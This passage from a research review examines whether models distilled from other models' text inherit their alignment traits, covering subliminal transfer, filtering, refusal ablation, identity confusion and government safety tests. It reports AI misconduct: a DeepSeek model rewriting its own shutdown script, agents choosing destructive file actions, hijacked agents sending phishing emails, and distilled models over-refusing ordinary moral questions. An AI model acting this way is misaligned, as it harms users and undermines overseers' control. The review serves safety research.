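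A developer with text-only access could carry out the second half of this procedure, leaving tokens out of the SFT loss, because it requires only the student. But they could not find the right tokens without each teacher's prediction after every prefix. If the provider allowed prefilling, the developer could request one token at a time, but the harm-accepting teacher's answers alone contain 3.7 million tokens, so this would take at least 3.7 million calls for each of the two teachers.

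The lack of a second teacher is harder to overcome. Tang and Yen could compare two versions of one model that differed mainly in disposition, but no developer has a matching harm-avoiding version of Claude or GPT. An unrelated open model would disagree with the closed teacher for many other reasons, such as style and knowledge. A developer might approximate a second version by giving the closed model a different system prompt, but would first have to guess which trait to look for. Nobody has tested either substitute on these data.

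### Rewriting the answers

Paraphrasing a teacher's answers requires only their text, so it is an obvious defence against inheriting the teacher's traits when the teacher is closed. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained students paraphrase all the Qwen teachers' answers, then trained every student on every set of paraphrases. In all nine combinations, students of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm significantly more often than students of the harm-accepting teacher. The gap was about 26 points when Qwen2.5-7B learned from Granite's paraphrases but about 4 when Ministral learned from its own.

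One explanation is that the paraphrases stayed close to the originals. After Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words from divergence positions, where the two teachers disagreed, were still somewhere in the text. Around 65% were again at divergence positions, compared with 6% to 12% of randomly chosen words.

Rewriting can also introduce a new disposition. Ministral was initially the least harm-avoiding of the three students. When it rewrote the teachers' answers, Qwen2.5-7B ended up 10 to 27 points less harm-avoiding than before training, whichever teacher had written the originals. A developer who uses a second model to clean up the first one's text therefore has to check both models.

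### Safety training after distillation

Tang and Yen next tried to repair students of the harm-accepting Qwen teacher by using DPO on 5,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a general safety dataset, with the safer response as the chosen one. For comparison, they did the same with students of the original Qwen teacher.

| Student | Teacher | Harm avoidance before DPO | Harm avoidance after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
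| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 45.6 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 39.3 |
| Granite | Original | 44.7 | 72.5 |
| Granite | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 65.5 |

DPO improved every student, but students of different teachers still differed. For Granite, this may matter little in practice, since the harm-accepting teacher's student ended up far more harm-avoiding than the original teacher's student had been before DPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the harm-accepting teacher's student was still less harm-avoiding after DPO than the original teacher's student had been before it. A refusal test would not have revealed this problem, because the same student's compliance on HarmBench had fallen from 20.5% to 4.0%.

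SFT on 5,000 responses from the same safety dataset reduced harm avoidance to below 8% for all four students and raised their compliance with HarmBench requests to at least 60%.

Diluting the data worked better. When half the answers came from the original teacher instead of the harm-accepting one, Qwen2.5-7B was statistically indistinguishable from a student trained only on the original teacher's answers. Granite needed three quarters of the answers to come from the original teacher. A developer using closed teachers could also mix sources, but would not know which teacher's answers were diluting the other's.

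### Unsafe habits that survive filtering

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied a habit that appears in a model's actions. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, including "remove", "purge" and "clean". They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

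They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action. It chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Part of this increase came from the length of the teacher's plans rather than from the teacher's habit. The plans were much shorter than the original model's, and training on short plans made students commit to an action at once. When the teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, its student still chose a destructive action in 6.9% of trials.

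In a second test, the agent could investigate before acting, and its tool calls were executed. The biased teacher's student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 11.2% for the reversible teacher's student and 6.4% for the original model. When a task explicitly forbade destruction, students of biased teachers mostly obeyed.

Results varied greatly between training runs. The three Llama students chose destruction in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials in the first test. A Qwen2.5-7B student of the Llama teacher averaged 25.5% over three runs, against 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one run was well below the original. This is only modest evidence of transfer between model families.

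A stricter filter did not reduce transfer. Dang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B to flag any plan that even hinted at disposal. It flagged all five destructive plans they had planted as a test, but only one of the 1,200 plans in the filtered data. Students trained without that plan still chose destruction in 41.8% of trials.

The filter might even help transmit the habit. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, depending on the run, but almost none of the control teachers' plans. If the teacher proposed deletion whenever a task involved old files, the filter would remove all those plans, and the student would see no examples of handling old files safely. Each remaining plan would pass inspection, so the gap would be visible only in the dataset as a whole. But selection cannot fully explain the transmission, because with larger Qwen models as both teacher and student,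 the habit still passed on even though the filter kept most of the data.

### How much passes on when a teacher stops refusing?

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, varied how unsafe the teacher was. They weakened refusals in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B by subtracting a "refusal direction" from the models' activations, more strongly in some versions than in others. Each version answered the same harmless prompts, drawn from a set of 1,000, and a fresh copy of the same model trained on its answers. The transfer ratio is

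$$\tau=\frac{\text{student's attack success rate}-\text{control student's rate}}{\text{weakened teacher's rate}-\text{original teacher's rate}}$$

The control student learned from the original teacher's answers to the same prompts. A ratio of 0 means that the student inherited none of the damage, and 1 means that it inherited all of it. The attack success rates are percentages on 100 harmful requests:

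| Strength of the change | None (control) | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 teacher | 1 | 14 | 45 | 94 | 97 |
| Llama 2 student | 2 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 33 |
| Llama 2 transfer ratio | – | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 teacher | 4 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5 student | 6 | 12 | 25 | 41 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5 transfer ratio | – | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Llama students stayed safe until the teacher had almost stopped refusing, while Qwen students became less safe more steadily. At a strength of 0.25, the Qwen student's rate is 54 points above the control's and the teacher's is 88 points above its original level, a ratio of 0.61. The small differences at lower strengths could be chance, since each rate comes from only 100 requests.

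These results provide evidence on refusals that *Imprinting* could not, because the teachers here differed on harmful requests. But teacher and student always had the same base model, the condition most favourable to transfer, so the ratios do not predict what happens when a Qwen student learns from a GPT teacher. Konig and colleagues also did not test a random change of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to refusals.

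### Does access to probabilities make inheritance stronger?

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways to learn from a misaligned teacher on harmless prompts. One student trained on the teacher's text with SFT, another matched the teacher's full next-token distribution on that text, and a third learned by on-policy distillation. The teacher's misalignment transferred in all three cases. The two methods that use the teacher's probabilities transferred similar amounts, both more than SFT.

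A student may therefore inherit less when its developer can see only the teacher's text and not the probabilities, at least when teacher and student have the same base model, as they did here. Askin and colleagues also kept the teacher fixed and changed the data, for example to maths problems. The data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined the kinds of task where it appeared most. Training on a misaligned teacher's maths solutions can thus affect the student's behaviour outside maths.

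Tang and Yen's results suggest the opposite when the student's base model differs from the teacher's. When their Qwen teachers only scored the students' own answers, the harm-avoidance gap averaged 7.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.1 for Granite, less than half the average gaps from SFT on the teachers' text. They ran the two methods with different settings and did not tune the scoring method, so the comparison is not fair. Still, the ranking of the methods may depend on whether the teacher and student share a base model.

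### What a data filter can establish

A filter can confirm that a dataset lacks the words, topics or wrong answers it looks for, which is useful because students learn a bad habit most easily from text that openly shows it. But the filter can't determine the disposition of the model that wrote the text. Tang and Yen's two Qwen datasets would pass the same checks for correctness and harmful content, yet they moved students in opposite directions.

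Deeper audits mostly need access that closed providers withhold. Hu and colleagues used the probabilities and gradients of the teacher's base model to search for the system prompt that makes a dataset of numbers most probable. The prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 attempts. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that the training gradients on such data correlate with the teacher's steering vector, but a developer cannot extract that vector from Claude or GPT. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) argues that the signal's dependence on shared starting weights limits what an audit can detect.

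The student's weights are always available. Amjith and colleagues compared students' weights before and after training and translated the change into words. This identified the trait of nearly every student without using the teacher or the training data. Their students shared the teacher's base model and had simple traits, such as a favourite animal or colour, whereas a willingness to accept small risks to people may not reduce to a single word.

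Testing the student's behaviour is the most direct option. A developer can train two students on different teachers' answers to the same questions, then compare the students on ambiguous decisions as well as plainly harmful requests. This requires only text from the teachers. If both teachers are closed, the comparison shows which one produces the more cautious student, but it could miss a trait that both teachers share.

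## How has the practice shaped the alignment of open-weight models?

Researchers can give a teacher model a known disposition and test whether its students inherit it. They can't run this test on most released models, because the developers haven't published the training data or the versions from before training on a teacher's text. The available evidence ranges from traces of a teacher in the student's wording, which reveal little about alignment, to safety tests, which measure alignment but rarely show what caused the results.

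### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

The easiest trace to notice is a model that gives the wrong name. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a LessWrong forum post, used Claude to ask 102 models questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese, without a system prompt. Of these, 36 or 38 (the post gives both figures) identified themselves as a different model on at least one question. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did so 39% of the time and introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi".

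Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, pressed 16 models harder by hiding the question about identity in stories, puzzles and images, and following up to three times if a model avoided answering. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74% and Kimi K2.5 in 61%, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. These figures count any wrong identity, not just Claude or ChatGPT. Some prompts also told the model to work out the answer from clues, which may have encouraged guessing.

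Nathan Lambert attributes such mistakes in Chinese models to SFT on Claude's text. A student trained to predict that text learns which tokens tend to appear together, including the teacher's name. Lambert thinks the student learns the name mainly from reasoning tokens that developers have managed to extract, and that final answers alone would probably not cause the mistakes.

A model can also learn in pretraining that an assistant usually calls itself ChatGPT, because people have posted chatbot conversations online since late 2022. Closed models misidentify themselves too. In the LessWrong survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Google's Gemini Pro once identified itself in Chinese as Baidu's Wenxin, and Chinese web text is a more likely reason than distillation from Baidu. When iFlytek's Spark appeared to say that OpenAI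 had developed it, iFlytek attributed this to training data that many developers share.

*I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found false identities in 7 of 27 models. It attributed them to hallucination rather than copying because the models' outputs had different distributions from those of the models they claimed to be. That is good evidence against a company simply relabelling another company's model. It does not rule out SFT on some of the other model's responses, since a student model can learn from a teacher and still write quite differently.

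*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used jailbreak prompts and compared responses to look for signs of distillation. Most of the models it tested showed strong signs, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao among the exceptions. Base models, which have not gone through post-training, showed more signs than aligned ones. This suggests that much of the exposure to other models' text happens in pretraining, although developers can add a teacher's text at that stage too. Some jailbreak prompts involved role play, which may itself have led models to claim a false identity.

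If a model calls itself by another model's name, that is modest evidence of distillation. Suppose 60% of models fine-tuned on Claude's text sometimes call themselves Claude, as do 30% of models exposed to such text only through web data. If a model were equally likely to be in either group, observing it call itself Claude would raise the probability that it was fine-tuned on Claude's text from 50% to 67%.

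A model's giving its own name correctly is not good evidence that it wasn't trained on another model's responses either. Krishna and Jain found that the rate of false identities fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.6-Plus. They suspect that the developers trained the newer versions to know their own names, but did not test this. Developers can also delete responses that name the teacher, as Ai2 did for Tülu 3, so a student can learn much from a teacher without learning its name.

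### Identifying the teacher

A student may also pick up writing habits that are harder to notice and remove. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 students on text from five open-weight models and tried to identify each student's teacher. A classifier that used sequences of four parts of speech, such as determiner, adjective, noun and preposition, was right roughly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Overall similarity between the student's and teacher's texts was almost useless for identifying the teacher.

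Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by comparing the student with an earlier version of itself. They collect responses from each candidate teacher and measure how much easier that text has become for the student to predict. The score for candidate $k$ is

$$s_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_{\text{earlier}}\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)-\ell_{\text{student}}\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)\Big]$$

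where $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's response to prompt $x_i$ and $\ell$ is a model's average loss per token on it. Suppose the loss on Claude's text fell from 1.30 to 1.00 between the two versions, while the loss on Llama's text fell from 0.90 to 0.88. The student still finds Llama's text easier to predict, but the scores are 0.30 for Claude and 0.02 for Llama, so Claude is the more likely teacher. The method uses the probabilities of the student and its earlier version, but needs only text from the teacher.

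Rawat and colleagues' method identified the correct teacher for all 19 students they trained themselves. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates for all seven released models known to have learned from R1. But when they compared only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method failed for all seven. Closed providers usually hide the full reasoning, so the method is weakest for the teachers in the current dispute.

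Deciding whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher is harder, because the score has to pass a threshold. Accuracy was 83% when the researchers had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, and 61% when they had set it without any of that teacher's students. In the second case, the method also named a wrong teacher for 5 of the 19 students when the real teacher was missing from the list.

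Rawat and colleagues also tested three models whose teachers are unknown, and treat the results as preliminary. For QwQ-32B, the best match was R1, which was released between QwQ's preview and its final version. For R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top among the candidate teachers. R1 also showed a preference for unusual Unicode characters that is typical of o1's text, but it was about 13 times as strong as in students the researchers had trained on o1's responses. Something else probably contributed, perhaps the choice of the much older DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the earlier version. For OpenAI's gpt-oss, the only earlier OpenAI model in the main test was GPT-2 XL, and the results are too uncertain to support any conclusion.

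Correctly identifying a student's teacher does not show that the student has adopted the teacher's values. In one experiment, the method identified the teacher after the student had trained on only 32 of its responses, over two training steps, the first of which left the weights unchanged. A single small update can therefore leave a detectable trace without making the student noticeably more cautious, honest or likely to refuse. Conversely, Tang and Yen's students inherited differences in harm avoidance from ordinary science answers that gave no obvious sign of which model wrote them.

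### Similar answers from different models

If many developers train models on responses from the same few teachers, those models might converge on the same ideas as well as the same phrases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 open and closed models 100 questions that have no single right answer. They converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and measured the similarity between vectors. Among the 25 models they examined most closely, the average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and it was 0.81 for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both of these models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching".

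Jiang and colleagues compared these scores with similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired responses, most of which answered different questions. This comparison exaggerates the convergence, because two answers about iPhone cases will share vocabulary even if their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of them still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people answering the same questions.

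The cause of the similarity between models' answers is even less certain. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes but did not test them. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 81% of the responses compared it to a river. The figure was 90% for responses from 43 open-weight models in the original study. The prompts and the ages of the models differed slightly, so the gap means little. But these developers' models also gave very uniform answers, which could come from ordinary human writing or similar preference training. Agreement between an open model and GPT is therefore weak evidence that one learned from the other.

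### Refusals kept, deleted or never collected

Refusals are closer to what most people mean by alignment, and whether a student model learns them depends heavily on how its training data was collected. In 2023, volunteers deleted ChatGPT's refusals and moral warnings from the ShareGPT conversations and published the edited versions. Other collections, including the one used to train Vicuna, still contained many of them.

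Deleting refusals changes the behaviour policy more than one would expect from the number of deleted examples. If a teacher refuses 90% of harmful requests and a collector removes every refusal, the student sees only compliant answers to harmful requests, even though the teacher usually refused. If the student is unsafe, the collector's choice is a better explanation than anything inherent in distillation.

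Developers can also deliberately train a model on a teacher's refusals. Tülu 3's SFT data included GPT-4o's responses to safety prompts, and the 8B model refused almost all plainly unsafe requests even before preference training, though other safety data may have contributed. Safety training on a teacher's responses can also backfire. For example, training on o1-mini's responses made Gemma 2 2B easier to jailbreak.

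Many developers may never collect refusals. Someone who wants a better coding model will mostly send coding problems, which the teacher is unlikely to refuse. A provider's filter can also block a response before it reaches the developer, so the student is trained on neither a dangerous answer nor a written refusal.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but less well on offensive cybersecurity. If Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's responses, the filters would have kept advanced attack techniques out of the data, though this would not have taught Kimi K3 to refuse requests for them. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are consistent with this explanation, since the institute turned off the American models' system-level safeguards and found abilities that ordinary users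 can hardly reach. But the explanation assumes that Moonshot used Claude's responses, and differences in Moonshot's own cybersecurity training could produce the same gap.

### Safety tests of models with alleged closed teachers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations, some of these agents sent phishing emails or stole login details.

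According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, so the results exclude any filters in DeepSeek's own service. The American models complied with 5% to 12% of harmful requests under public jailbreaks. If that range includes gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, open weights alone cannot explain DeepSeek's poor result.

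Test results for newer models are less one-sided. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, would help develop software exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models. But the model appeared to resist jailbreaks and agent hijacking better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had evaluated. In preliminary tests of Kimi K3, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

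CAISI's results do not isolate the effect of distillation on safeguards, because the finished products it compared differ in pretraining data, safety training and many other respects. Nobody outside the companies can test the same model without the alleged closed-model data. US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Z.AI and Moonshot of distilling closed models, but Z.AI's GLM-5.2 still appears to be more robust than some of its rivals' models.

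### What happened to models trained on R1's text

The effects of distillation are easier to study when the developer has disclosed the teacher. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared ordinary instruction-tuned models with several kinds of reasoning model. Their distilled group contained four of DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another group, which they label SFT, contained three s1.1 models. These were also trained on R1's text, so both groups are versions of the same practice. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, while s1.1's developers used about 1,000.

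| Measure | Instruction-tuned | R1-Distill | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score with a neutral system prompt | 17.7 | 20.3 | 41.9 |
| Stereotyped answers with a neutral prompt (%) | 4.9 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Private details leaked after examples of leaking (%) | 96.5 | 49.7 | 88.2 |
| Private details leaked after examples of refusing (%) | 22.4 | 5.1 | 82.7 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions (%) | 0.5 | 32.0 | 82.7 |

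The R1-Distill models were only slightly more toxic than the instruction-tuned ones and leaked far fewer private details, but gave about twice as many stereotyped answers. They also refused nearly a third of ordinary moral questions. The s1.1 models did much worse on most measures, but not on stereotyping. Since R1 generated the training text for both groups, much of the difference must come from the amount of data, the starting models and other training details.

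On harmful requests from the HADES dataset, the instruction-tuned models that Kini and colleagues used for comparison had a safety score of 80%, while the four R1-Distill models scored 20%. The distilled models' score means an attack success rate of 80%, which is a serious weakness, but it does not show that distillation removed existing safeguards. DeepSeek built the distilled models on Qwen and Llama base models, which had never gone through the safety training that gave the instruction-tuned models their higher score.

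The student models may also have had few safeguards to learn from R1. CAISI's 94% result for R1-0528 suggests that R1 was easy to jailbreak, although CAISI tested a later version with different prompts. A weak student may have copied R1's safety quite accurately, or it may have failed to learn good safeguards that R1 had. Comparing the student only with another company's instruction-tuned model cannot distinguish between these explanations.

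### Do distilled models lose their teachers' safeguards?

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several closed-model developers, claims without giving measurements that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn "little, if any" of their source models' safety training. The claim is plausible when a developer collects only coding and reasoning text, and CAISI's results on exploit development fit it. Filters that run outside the teacher are certainly lost, since training on the teacher's text doesn't copy the filtering software.

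Distillation does not always leave a student without its teacher's safeguards. Tülu 3's developers used GPT-4o's text to teach refusals, and Konig and colleagues found that students sharing a base model with the teacher could inherit changes in refusal even from harmless prompts. A student built on a base model may still fail to acquire its teacher's safeguards, in which case it needs better safety data. A student that already refuses harmful requests may forget how to during distillation, so its training needs to protect that behaviour.

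Later training could explain some of the differences between released models. Lambert argues that SFT on a teacher's text is only the start of post-training. That argument concerns capability, but the later stages can also add or erode safeguards. Kimi misidentified itself less often in the later of two versions, which shows how quickly an inherited habit can change, though a model's name is much easier to correct than its response to unfamiliar jailbreaks.

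Developers' priorities matter too, including where they put their safeguards. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by Concordia AI, which studies AI safety in China. A DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters, regardless of which teacher models it learned from. In December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approvals for online and open-weight releases. The policy may improve later models, but it also suggests that some differences between American and Chinese models reflect what their developers chose to require.

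The student's base model is another possible source of unsafe behaviour. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small students on responses from seven open-weight reasoning models. Each teacher received harmful and harmless requests with the relevant safety policy, and wrote out its reasoning before answering. A reward model then removed unsuitable answers. Larger teachers wrote safer responses to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer.

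The students often gave both safe and unsafe answers to the same request. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student's internal activations with those of its base model and found them more alike on unsafe answers than on safe ones. They then had each student write eight answers and chose the one with the least similar activations, which reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average across three benchmarks. This supports the idea that some unsafe behaviour is left over from the base model, although similar activations alone do not prove where the behaviour came from.

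### A comparison that would separate the causes

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same prompts and change one thing at a time. One copy would learn from a closed teacher, another from an open-weight teacher, and a third from responses written without either teacher. The researchers would make two versions of each dataset, one with refusals and one without, and test every student before and after giving it the same safety training. Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show how much the results depend on the base model.

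If only the students of closed teachers became unsafe, that would strongly support the closed labs' claim. If every student without refusals in its data became unsafe, the data collector's choices would be the better explanation. If the differences disappeared after safety training, developers' later choices would matter more than the teacher. The tests should cover harmless requests and difficult decisions as well as harmful requests.

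Existing studies cover parts of this design. Pathmanathan and Huang varied both teacher and student and tested students again after reinforcement learning, but all their teachers had open weights and all their data came from a process designed to teach safety. *More is Less* included GPT-4o as a closed teacher and found almost the same attack success rate with its responses as with those of larger open models. This is evidence that closed teachers have no special effect, but it comes from training on preference pairs with a fixed winner, not SFT on ordinary text. Neither study trained students on data with and without the teacher's refusals and then gave them all the same later training.

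Tülu 3 would be a practical starting point, since Ai2 has published its data for every stage. Researchers could replace the GPT-4o responses in its SFT data with an open model's, repeat the later stages and compare the results. They could not do the same for Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 unless Moonshot and Z.AI released the data and earlier versions of those models.
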